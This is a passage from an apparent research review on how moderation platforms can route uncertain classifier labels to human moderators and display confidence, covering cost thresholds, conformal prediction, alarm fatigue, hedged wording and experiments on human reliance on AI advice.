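The mistake also changes which posts count as worth reviewing. The study sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an error, so under the correct rule a review is worthwhile only if the label has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The published formula halves that threshold to 32%.

The study's scores imply that GPT-4o-mini's 148 escalated cases included 105 errors and 43 right answers, while 45 errors went unreviewed. If a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, the correct total is about $118. The published figure of $38 fits these counts only if the ratio was nearer 0.71, which would make the total about $127, the same as with no review. The study's check on other cost ratios is also inconsistent. This model's relative cost falls from 78 at a ratio of 0.4 to 38 at 0.64, then rises to 178 at 0.9, but the cost of a fixed set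 of reviews can only rise as each review becomes more expensive.

Automatically reversing the 148 answers might have been cheaper than reviewing them. If all of them were a plain yes or no, reversing them would have corrected 105 errors and created 43, leaving 88 errors at a cost of about $75.

The method can still save money where errors cost much more than reviews. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, the same 148 reviews would cut the total cost by about 60%.

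### Conformal prediction

Unlike the cost rule, conformal prediction doesn't need trustworthy probabilities. It needs only a score and a set of recent posts with known labels, and it returns a set of plausible labels instead of one. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) gives the standard recipe, which works as follows for a target of 90%.

1. Take 999 labelled posts that the classifier did not train on.
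2. For each post, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1. A high result means that the correct label surprised the classifier.
3. Sort the 999 results from lowest to highest and take the 900th as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new post, calculate the same result for each possible label, and keep every label whose result is no higher than the cutoff.

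The snow post has a 0.62 probability for "violation" and 0.38 for "keep". Subtracting each probability from 1 gives 0.38 for "violation" and 0.62 for "keep". Both results are below the 0.65 threshold, so the set contains both labels and the system flags the post for review. If a post has a 0.95 probability of being a violation, the result for "keep" is 0.95, which is above the threshold, so the set contains only "violation" and the system doesn't flag the post.

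If the new post comes from the same mix as the 999, the result for its correct label is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 900, so the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct label.

With two labels, this method is a confidence threshold set from the data. Here it flags every post scoring between 0.35 and 0.65. It does not change the order of posts, so it cannot find errors that the classifier made with high confidence.

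The guarantee is an average over many posts, so it does not mean that any one post's label has a 90% chance of being right. Suppose 300 of 1,000 new posts get both labels. Those 300 sets always contain the correct label, so all 100 permitted failures can fall among the other 700 posts. The unflagged labels would then be right only about 86% of the time. Even when the average is 90%, the rate can be much lower for one language or one kind of violation.

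The guarantee also fails when what people post changes. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) notes that the method assumes exchangeable data, meaning that old and new posts could be swapped without changing the statistics. An emoji newly used as code for a drug breaks that assumption. If the "correct" label is a majority vote, the guarantee covers only how often the set contains the majority's answer.

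A system that flags only sets with two labels can miss uncertain posts when the classifier is accurate. If the classifier is right on 95% of posts and the target is 90%, the cutoff will be below 0.50, and no set can contain both labels. With a cutoff of 0.30, the snow post gets an empty set because neither label reaches a probability of 0.70, so the system would not flag it. The platform needs a target above the classifier's accuracy, or a rule that flags empty sets as well.

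### Adding predicted disagreement

Villate-Castillo and colleagues built a model that predicts both a comment's toxicity label and how much annotators would disagree about it. The disagreement score runs from 0 when annotators are unanimous to 1 when they are evenly split, and a 60/40 split scores 0.8. Conformal prediction turns the label into a set of labels and the disagreement score into a range. The system sends a comment to a moderator if the set contains both labels or if the top of the range passes a threshold that moderators choose. A team with little time could raise the threshold so that only closely divided comments pass it.

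The researchers trained and tested the model on news comments that at least ten annotators had labelled. About 39% of the comments were toxic, far more than in live traffic. They report three measures of review:

- The share of comments flagged for an uncertain label that the model had in fact labelled wrongly was between 0.35 and 0.42.
- The share of truly disputed comments that the system caught was 0.85 or 0.95, because the researchers set the threshold to reach those figures.
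- A combined score, the harmonic mean of the first two, was between about 0.50 and 0.58.

The combined score is hard to interpret because one part concerns wrong labels and the other concerns disagreement among annotators. A high score therefore does not mean that the system found most of the wrong labels.

The disagreement forecasts were also imprecise. In one typical version, the range was 0.64 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so a forecast of 0.40 meant anything from 0.08 to 0.72. At a threshold that caught 85% of the disputed comments, this version also flagged 56% of the undisputed ones. Moderators could raise the threshold to get fewer flags, but they would then miss more disputes. No moderators used the system in the study, so it is not known whether they would find a good setting.

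Predicting disagreement did little to help find wrong labels. With the same conformal method, a model trained only on toxicity had mislabelled 40.8% of its flagged comments, compared with at most 42.0% for the versions that also predicted disagreement.

### False alarms

In that test, roughly six in ten of the comments flagged as uncertain had the right label. The proportion would be higher on most platforms, because there are fewer errors to find. The table shows the results for 100,000 posts if a flag marks 80% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones.

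| Classifier's error rate | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Share of flagged labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,000 | 8,000 | 33% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 9,500 | 70% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 9,800 | 86% |
| 1% | 800 | 9,900 | 93% |

The flag is equally good in every row. At a 2% error rate, a moderator who checks seven flagged posts will find about one mistake.

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports a similar result for software discussions. An automatic check flagged 1,874 conversations that a language model had already labelled, about 1.5% of the total. Two annotators reviewed them and changed 169 labels, leaving about 91% unchanged. In 155 of the changed cases, the model had missed toxicity. The review took around 16 hours, or nearly six minutes per correction. The annotators could see the model's label and explanation,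 which may have led them to accept some wrong labels.

A low-confidence flag can be working correctly even when most of the labels it marks are right. If there are only two possible labels and the scores are calibrated, a system that picks the likelier label for each post will be right at least half the time, even on the posts it is least certain about. A flag that means "this label has a 30% chance of being wrong" is accurate if 70% of the labels it marks are right. But a moderator who reads it as "this label is wrong" will see most flags as false alarms.

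After many false alarms, people usually respond more slowly, ignore some alarms or switch them off. Research on alarms in aircraft, hospitals and control rooms calls this the cry-wolf effect. The reaction is partly sensible, since an alarm that is usually false deserves less attention, but it also leads people to miss some real alarms. When alarms miss problems, people stop relying on silence as a sign that all is well and check everything. Moving the threshold for a single flag to reduce false alarms increases missed problems, and vice versa.

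Multi-level alarms, also called likelihood alarms, are one response. They use different signals for a possible problem and a probable one. In the 2% row of the table, a platform might split its 11,400 flagged posts like this:

| Level | Posts | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 1,500 | 600 | 40% |
| Weak flag | 9,900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Moderators who open a post with a strong flag now find a mistake two times in five instead of one in seven, so they have more reason to keep reading such posts carefully. But the classifier is no better at finding errors than before, and 1,000 of the 1,600 wrong labels still carry the weak flag, which moderators may learn to ignore.

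The cost rule can help set the boundary between flag levels. If an error costs $2, a review costs $0.20 and moderators are right 90% of the time, a review is worthwhile only when the label has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The average post with a weak flag does not meet that condition, so the platform could hide weak flags and spend moderators' time on strong ones.

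## Ways of showing uncertainty on the moderator's screen

A moderator may spend less than 30 seconds on a flagged post, so the screen has to make the classifier's uncertainty clear almost at a glance. The classifier's confidence estimate can appear as a number, a word, a colour or a sentence, and each form leaves out some information. The table shows four invented displays for the post "Fresh snow, message me", which the classifier labels a violation with a confidence of 0.62.

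| Form | On the screen | What a hurried moderator might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Violation, 62%" | It probably breaks the rule, so remove it |
| Band | "Violation, low confidence" | It is probably harmless |
| Frequency | "Moderators removed 6 of 10 similar posts" | Colleagues would remove it |
| Reason for doubt | "'Snow' could mean cocaine or weather" | Check who posted it |

The conclusion drawn from the band is wrong because a violation is still more likely than not. Only the stated reason suggests what to do next, but it doesn't show how likely a violation is.

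### Percentages and frequencies

A percentage lets a moderator compare posts precisely if the moderator knows what it measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight US chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about confidence displays. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Most still preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact.

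"62% chance that this post breaks the drug rule" rules out most of these misreadings, whereas "Confidence: 62%" allows all of them.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence label, a more prominent label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing.

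Participants rated answers marked as high confidence only slightly more accurate than those marked as low confidence (3.77 versus 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5). The study found no evidence that this gap depended on the form of the display. Participants trusted answers with a confidence label slightly more than those with a percentage, but this difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Each participant saw only one screenshot, so they had no chance to learn what "85%" meant in practice. A moderator who sees hundreds of scores a day might learn this if the tool also showed which of the classifier's labels turned out to be wrong.

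A frequency, such as "7 of 10 similar posts broke this rule", shows that the figure describes a group of past posts. The moderator still needs to know whether "similar" means the same words, the same community or the same score. Ten posts is a small sample, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. If the figure counts past removals, it includes any mistakes moderators made, and a moderator who follows it will repeat them. Warren and colleagues did not test frequencies.

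### Vote counts and histograms

"7 of 10" could also be a count of votes by models, moderators or simulated jurors. The screen should show who voted and what they chose, as in "7 of 10 moderators voted to keep this post". The "2/5 experts" count on the Mixture of Moderation Experts card does not show both.

A histogram shows how opinions are spread, which an average hides. Suppose twelve annotators rate a post's toxicity from 0 to 4. Six ratings of 0 and six of 4 average 2, and so do twelve ratings of 2. The histogram has two peaks in the first case and a single bar in the second, so a moderator can see whether the annotators are divided or agree that the post is moderately toxic. Venire, a research system for Reddit moderators, uses a histogram. Histograms take longer to read than a single number, though, and any predicted votes in them still need to be labeled as predictions.

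### Bands and colours on Wikipedia

Moderators can read score bands quickly but can't see the cutoffs. If "medium" runs from 0.60 to 0.80, scores of 0.61 and 0.79 look the same, while 0.79 and 0.81 look different.

Wikipedia gives the volunteers who check recent edits a set of graded filters, based on a classifier's predictions of which edits are damaging. Wikimedia's approved text for the interface describes what each filter finds and how accurately:

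| Filter | What it finds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely good | Almost all problem-free edits | High |
| May have problems | Most flawed or damaging edits | Lower |
| Likely have problems | Half of flawed or damaging edits | Medium |
| Very likely have problems | The most obvious 10% of flawed or damaging edits | High |

Volunteers learn more from these descriptions than they would from a band alone. Most edits marked "very likely have problems" are bad, but the filter misses nine in ten bad edits, so volunteers can't assume that an edit without that label is fine.

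Volunteers can use colour to get around this trade-off. The help page *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters* suggests filtering broadly and highlighting what matters most. For example, a volunteer can list every edit that "may have problems" and colour the ones that "very likely" do, so that the most suspicious edits stand out while the others stay on the list. Volunteers choose the colours themselves and can also use them for other things, so the same colour may mean different things on two people's screens. In an example from *Help:New filters for edit review/Highlighting function*, green marks edits by newcomers and blue marks edits by slightly more experienced users.

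The labels also mean different things on different wikis. According to the help page on filters, "Likely have problems" catches 91% of problem edits on Polish Wikipedia but 34% on English Wikipedia. The standard description, "half", matches neither figure. A platform that copies this design should write the description for each language from test results in that language.

*ORES review tool* describes a simpler Wikipedia tool that highlights edits the classifier rates as probably damaging and marks them with a red "r". The mark disappears once a volunteer has checked the edit, and volunteers can choose whether the tool flags more or fewer edits. Red suits a mark for probable damage, but on a screen where red already means "violation", using it for uncertainty could make an uncertain case look like a violation.

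### Worded hedges

A language model can also express doubt in words, but small changes in wording have large effects on how often people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". The figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase, so the gap between the last two may be only eight people. Even so, a platform should not let a model choose its own hedges if moderators are meant to compare them across posts.

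*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person and impersonal hedges in a study of 404 US crowdworkers. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine that was wrong on half of the questions. One of these groups saw plain answers, while in the other two, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or "It's not clear, but it seems".

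| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with plain answers. They also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. People without the AI did best, but the AI in this study was wrong half the time.

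In the first-person group, accuracy was almost the same on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%). The hedges therefore seem to have made people warier of the whole system, but a moderator needs to know which labels to doubt. Because the researchers placed the hedges at random, participants could not have used them to tell which answers to doubt. Hedges based on a well-calibrated score might work better.

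The two kinds of hedge also led people to explain the doubt differently. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely than those who saw impersonal hedges to blame the system's own limits (20.7% compared with 7.4%), and less likely to blame a hard question or conflicting information (41.3% compared with 51.5%). A moderation tool could therefore match its wording to the reason for the doubt, using "The classifier may not recognize this emoji" for a post with new slang and "People often disagree about jokes like this" for the bombing survivor's joke.

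When a model's explanation contains no hedge, people find it hard to tell whether the model is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 US participants to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60.

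Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their AUC was 0.54 when they saw long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a short hedge. A long, fluent explanation of why a post breaks a rule could therefore make a moderator trust a wrong label more.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" fitted the internal probability. In those ratings, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. Moderators usually know more about their rules and communities than these participants knew about the subjects they were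 tested on.

The models in that study are now old, but Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If moderation follows the same pattern, uncorrected hedges would sound too sure on borderline posts and too doubtful on obvious ones.

General warnings are a poor substitute for hedges on particular answers. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about AI health information lowered people's trust in the models but not their confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on them. Microsoft's design guidance gives examples of hedges, such as "I am 60% confident that", but warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

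### Sets of possible labels

The screen can also show the sets of plausible labels from conformal prediction. If the only labels are "keep" and "violation", a set adds little to a low-confidence flag, but sets are more informative when there are several rules. "Harassment or hate speech" means that the post should probably be removed and only the reason is uncertain, while "harassment or no violation" means that it is uncertain whether to remove the post at all.

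Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such sets with 600 paid participants recruited online. In one task, people chose which of ten emotions a Reddit comment expressed. One group had no help, another always saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal set, which was shorter when the model was more certain and averaged 2.49 labels. People with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those with three labels. Both groups did better than people without help. People with conformal sets also did better than those with fixed lists on the other two tasks, one involving photographs and the other names in Wikipedia sentences.

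The gain was largest when the set contained a single label, so sets helped most on the easy comments and much less on the doubtful ones that moderators would see. The model alone was right on 67.2% of the Reddit comments, more than people got right even with its help.

The screen showed participants a "92% probability" that the answer was one of the listed labels. Like any conformal guarantee, that figure is an average, so a more accurate message would be "Across all posts, lists like this include the right label 92% of the time". The screen also didn't show which label was most likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no settled account of how a person should best use such a list. A moderator might pick only from the list, or treat it as one piece of evidence and sometimes choose a label outside it.

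### Highlighted words and stated reasons

Highlighting can mark the words in a post that support the classifier's label. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested this with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat, which makes it one of the few experiments on people who do this work for a living. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three versions:

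- the post alone
- the post with a general description of the rule it was said to break
- the post with highlighted phrases, tagged with their role, such as "target" or "dehumanising comparison".

Moderators took about 18 seconds per post on average. The general description did not change their speed, but the tagged phrases saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. That is about nine minutes a day for someone handling 400 posts. Nine moderators became significantly faster, thirteen showed no significant change and three became slower. All three had seen the tagged version first, when they were still getting used to unfamiliar posts. Accuracy did not change significantly, even on posts with wrong explanations.

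Human annotators supplied the tags, and the researchers deliberately made some of them wrong so that 80% of posts had a correct explanation. The best published model for producing such tags was much less accurate. The experiment also tested explanations of why a post broke a rule, not of why the classifier might be mistaken.

The study still suggests how to write a reason for doubt. Of the moderators, 80% looked at general rule descriptions only when unsure and 12% ignored them, but 60% consistently used the tagged phrases. Moderators may likewise ignore a stock reason from the classifier, such as "evidence missing" or "policy unclear". A specific reason, such as "The post replies to a deleted comment" or "The rule does not mention cannabis seeds", gives them something to check.

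Highlighting can instead mark the words a language model was unsure about when it wrote an answer. This is easy to confuse with highlighted evidence, but it had a different effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US crowdworkers eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. A fourth group saw no information about uncertainty.

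In one study, shading words to show uncertainty raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about as much when the AI was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%) as when it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%), possibly because a few red words make the rest of an answer look reliable. None of the displays tested significantly changed accuracy. Shading can also mislead because a model may split probability between two synonyms that state the same fact, or give high probability to the words of a false statement. Each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the results can't separate the effect of the shading from the effect of the method.

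### One line first, details on request

No single form of display covers every question a moderator might have, and showing every form at once would slow down the easy decisions. A common compromise is a one-line summary that the moderator can expand for more detail, as on the Mixture of Moderation Experts card. For the snow post, the line might be "Possible drug sale, 62% likely: 'snow' could mean cocaine or weather". Expanding it could show the poster's recent posts, the wording of the rule and decisions on similar cases.

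Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred details that expanded beneath an answer over details in a separate pop-up. They also wanted to see the exact passage that supported a claim, because with only a link they had to find it themselves. But one said that in a rush she would probably not check the sources, and people may overstate how much they check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Anything that could change the decision should therefore appear on the first line.

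A detailed uncertainty display can also lead people to check less. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw the diagram of reasoning steps clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty display. They also searched the web less often and were no more accurate. A moderator who sees an elaborate diagram of the classifier's reasoning might likewise not open the thread, so a link to the thread should come before the diagram.

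### Separating severity, confidence and disagreement

Some commercial tools show different measures for different kinds of content. Stream's *Confidence scores and severity levels*, a lesson for moderators who use the company's software, explains that text gets one of four severity levels, from low to critical, while images and videos get a confidence score from 0 to 100. It warns that confidence does not indicate how harmful the content is.

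Stream's severity levels don't show moderators how uncertain a judgment is. One of its examples of high severity is "I'm going to punch you in the face", which two friends could write as a joke. The low level covers "minor or borderline cases", so it groups harmless insults with uncertain ones. Image scores don't indicate severity, so the moderator has to judge it from the category. An image with a score of 98 could show anything from mild nudity to extreme violence.

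The lesson is also unclear about what confidence measures. It defines the score as how certain the system is that an image contains a violation, but its example of a false positive is a swimsuit photo flagged as "Underwear/Swimwear" at 65%. That category is correct, even though the photo may not break any rule. Moderators need to know whether 65% is the system's confidence that the photo shows swimwear or that it breaks a rule. The confidence bands also leave a gap, since medium ends at 90% and high starts at 95%, so a score of 93% belongs to neither.

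Showing severity, the chance of a violation and expected human disagreement as separate fields would avoid much of this confusion. The values below are invented.

| Post | Severity if it is a violation | Chance of a violation | Expected disagreement among moderators | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague message that may be a bomb threat | Critical | 30% | Low | Review at once, with the full thread |
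| "Fresh snow, message me" | Medium | 62% | Low | Check the poster's history |
| Survivor's bitter joke | Low | 45% | High | Ask a second moderator |
| Repeated spam link | Low | 98% | Low | Remove |

A single combined score could place a bomb threat next to a spam link, even though the threat needs urgent investigation and a moderator can deal with the link in one click.

Three fields take longer to read than one, and a moderator on a quota may read only the most prominent one. The platform can use all three to order the queue but show a field on the first line only when it should affect the decision. The spam link, for example, needs no note about disagreement. If the platform has no tested forecast of disagreement, it should leave that field blank, because a moderator could mistake a guess based on the confidence score for evidence of what colleagues think.

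## What showing confidence does to people's decisions

Showing uncertainty is useful only if it helps moderators make better decisions. Researchers test this by giving people an AI's answer, with or without a sign of how reliable it is, and comparing how often people's final answers are right. In these experiments, confidence scores can affect when people follow the AI, but they seldom make the final answers more accurate.

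None of the experiments described here studied professional moderators. Most participants were crowdworkers or students, and they judged incomes, facts, puzzles and chatbot conversations.

### Better reliance without better answers

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 crowdworkers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

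When participants could see how confident the AI was, they switched to its answer more often if its confidence was above 80%. Without that information, they switched about equally often at every confidence level. Seeing the AI's confidence therefore brought their reliance closer to its actual reliability, but their final answers were no more accurate.

The likely reason is that people and the AI found the same cases hard. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of its confidence. Low confidence was a good reason to doubt the AI's answer, but participants' own answers in those cases were even less likely to be right.

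The earlier formula for team accuracy has the same consequence for moderators. When they overrule an unsure classifier, they make the results worse in cases where it is still more accurate than they are, unless they can tell which of their own answers to trust.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by hiding marital status, the most informative fact, from the AI and telling these participants that it was hidden. This did not change how much they relied on the AI, but the advantage was small because the AI was only one point less accurate without that fact. A moderator who has read a whole thread may have much more information than a classifier that was given one post.

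### The limits of explanations

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence figure with a bar chart showing how much each fact had influenced the AI's prediction. Participants again switched about equally often whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Only nine people saw the chart, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

Other research supports this. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies, including *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), in which explanations and numerical confidence did not reliably improve people's reliance on AI and sometimes increased over-reliance. Explanations that set out the case for different answers reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

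An explanation can raise people's accuracy without helping them spot the AI's errors. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and this raised their accuracy because the AI was so much better than they were.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined results from many such experiments. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) reports its finding that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to Jain and colleagues, it also found that a team is more likely to outperform both when people are already better than the AI, or when the AI does only part of the task. A platform might therefore do better to find the cases that people judge better than the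 AI and send them only those.

### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this approach on fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot wrote for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The AI fact-checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a judgment. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common judgment. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that judgment.

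The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of the sentences, with an average of five or six ratings per sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was right more often than the AI (71.3% versus 60.5%).

If the AI decides the other 1,638 sentences and people decide these 280, the formula for team accuracy gives

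0.877 + (280 / 1,918) × (0.713 − 0.605) = 0.893.

The 10.8-point advantage applies to only 14.6% of the sentences, so across all of them it shrinks to 1.6 points, or about 30 more right answers. The improvement was statistically significant, but Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be smaller.

It also took several people per sentence. Individual raters in the next round of the study were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences, so using one such rater per sentence would raise the total to only 88.7%.

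Of the AI's roughly 236 errors, about 125 were on sentences where its confidence was above the cutoff. Raters never saw those sentences, so even perfect raters could not have raised accuracy above 93.5%.

### What to show on doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues next tested nine kinds of AI help on low-confidence sentences. They gave each kind of help to a separate group of crowdworkers, about 72 on average, while a tenth group worked without help. Some groups saw only search results, or search results with quotations selected as evidence. Others saw the AI's judgment, with or without its reasoning and a confidence score. One group saw two sets of reasoning for opposite judgments.

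The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The 45% figure is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

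Search results with evidence were the only kind of help that made raters significantly more accurate overall. They helped when the AI's judgment was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a quotation can be useful even when the AI's conclusion is wrong. Raters' accuracy without help is 69.3% in one of the paper's chart captions but 67.3% in its statistical appendix. The appendix figure fits the other results, but the finding holds with either.

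Adding the AI's reasoning and judgments helped raters more when the AI was right, but led many of them to accept its errors when it was wrong. The opposing arguments didn't cause over-reliance, but they didn't help either. Raters may have ignored them because that version was twice as long as the next longest.

Raters who saw a judgment with a confidence score also over-relied on the AI. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, while raters who saw only the judgment did not. This is weak evidence that the score itself did harm, because the largest non-significant effect was almost as big. Adding a confidence score to the evidence, reasoning and judgments did not increase over-reliance.

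Still, raters followed many of the wrong judgments, even though the screen should have marked all of them as low confidence. The scores for these 280 sentences ranged only from 50% to 62%, and the screen described 65% as "low". Because the range was so narrow, the scores could not have helped raters much to choose among the sentences. A moderation queue that contains only low-confidence posts has the same problem, because the platform has already used the score to select the posts and the remaining differences are too small to distinguish them well.

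Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Raters working without AI help got 67.1% right with the bonus on the sentences that the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% without it. But raters who were offered the bonus and saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgments still over-relied on the AI. An accuracy target in a moderation contract may not prevent over-reliance either.

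### How practice changes the result

Help that works for beginners can hinder experienced people. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of crowdworkers, individuals working without help had become more accurate, rising from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 low-confidence sentences. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the confidence score, got 70.0% of the 280 right, significantly fewer than those working alone.

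The table shows combined accuracy on all 1,918 sentences when a majority of raters decided the 280 and the AI decided the rest.

| Raters | Help | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First round | None | 89.3% |
| Intermediate round, open to earlier participants | Evidence | 91.3% |
| Later, more practised round | None | 90.3% |
| Later, more practised round | Evidence | 90.5% |
| Later, more practised round | Everything except confidence | 89.3% |
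| Later, more practised round | Everything including confidence | 88.9% |

The two-point gain in the study's best result, 91.3%, may not come only from evidence. Many of the raters who produced it may have had practice that the first-round raters lacked, and the number of ratings per sentence also varied between rounds. The comparison within the later round is therefore fairer. Both groups in that round were experienced, and evidence added only 0.2 points.

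Practice may not explain all of the improvement, because the groups compared across rounds were not made up of the same people. More capable raters may have been more likely to return. Either way, the results for novices did not hold for a more skilled group.

A platform might also want the display to train its moderators. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found that the display that best matches the AI's accuracy may not be the best one for teaching people to judge probabilities on their own. Participants practised with one of three displays of the same AI's predictions, then took a test without the AI. A score that suits moderators' current queue may therefore be less suitable for training them.

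### Showing the two likeliest answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) divided the work by confidence on a much wider mix of questions, including science, long documents and deception in conversations. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, and the crowdworkers' majority answer was correct on 49.9%. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to confirm the 0.4-point gain over the model alone.

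There was little room for improvement, since people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence also did not identify those questions. On the deception tasks, it distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues showed crowdworkers the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from people adopting answers that the AI already had right.

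Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the test that Jain and colleagues used, because participants did no worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong. The help did little to correct the AI's errors. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. When the researchers compared majority votes instead of individual answers, they found no significant differences.

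When a moderator can only choose "keep" or "remove", listing the two most likely answers adds nothing except the explanations, because there are no other answers. The method makes more sense when a moderator has to choose among a dozen rules.

The same study tested splitting each question into about nine smaller ones and asking people about those the AI was least sure of. This helped with some factual searches but failed completely on the deception tasks. In one kind of failure, the AI broke a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the speaker was being deceptive. A moderation tool that splits up a decision would still need to ask reviewers whether the post breaks the rule.

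### When probabilities help less than reasons

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared probabilities with explanations on two kinds of problem. In one experiment, 100 university students each solved ten visual pattern puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Twenty students worked without the AI and were right 24.6% of the time. The others saw the AI's answer by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the image, or the AI's probability for every option.

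All four groups with AI help scored far higher than the students working alone. Their averages ranged from 53.5% to 60.5% and did not differ significantly from one another. Students who saw probabilities did best, but their 60.5% is barely more than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer the AI gave. They corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for students who saw written explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

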